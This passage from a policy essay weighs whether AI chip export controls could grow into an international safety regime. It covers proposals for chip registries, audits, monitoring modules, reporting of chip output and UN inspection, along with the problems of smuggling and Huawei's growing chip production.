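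The club would also lose influence as China made more chips. In 2024 Belfield thought smuggling was small-scale and China was years, if not decades, away from making advanced chips on its own. Estimates of smuggling have since grown, and Huawei has overtaken Nvidia in China. But Huawei's output is still far smaller than Nvidia's, so foreign suppliers have a lot to offer or withhold.

If Huawei could later export chips in large numbers, a country that the club had refused could buy from Huawei instead. The Nuclear Suppliers Group includes Russia and China partly because both sell nuclear technology, and a chip regime might need to include China for the same reason. Gomes wants an open standard for the monitoring modules, which would let Huawei build its own version rather than trust an American one.

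### A step towards a safety regime, or an obstacle?

Belfield sees the current controls as the beginning of a non-proliferation regime. He wants governments to strengthen them with a chip registry, random audits and security features in the chips, and to decide later whether to use the controls to enforce safety standards. The United States has since moved in that direction. It has introduced customer checks for some data centres, and Congress is considering a location requirement.

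Those tools would serve a safety regime well, but the rules for using them would have to change. BIS mainly considers where a buyer is located or headquartered, while Belfield would consider whether a country supervises its developers.

Al Ramiah and colleagues treat the American regulations and the Dutch limits on ASML as precedents for a global regime. They value export controls because officials can use them to stop a dangerous buyer from accumulating chips. But their plan, the Pause Button, would also need every chip producer to report its output. The current controls make that harder by giving Chinese chipmakers good reason to keep their output secret. Washington could use the figures to find more gaps in the controls to close.

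Gomes sees export controls as both a step towards an international safety regime and an obstacle to one. Gomes argues that restrictions without a supervised alternative push buyers towards smugglers and unmonitored providers, citing an American case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. But since 2007, BIS has also let approved foreign companies, at first in China, receive certain goods without a licence for each shipment if they accept monitoring. Gomes would build on that approach by easing restrictions on chips with certified safety features.

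Accascina (2026), in *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, is more pessimistic. He argues that export decisions and private arrangements between laboratories and their home governments are becoming the permanent system, and that officials will find it easier to extend them than to replace them. He may well be right about how officials behave. He would like the United Nations to employ technical staff who can examine frontier laboratories' work, so that countries other than the United States and Britain could benefit from safety testing. But an inspection agency would still depend on the exporting countries to refuse chips to a government that ignored its findings.
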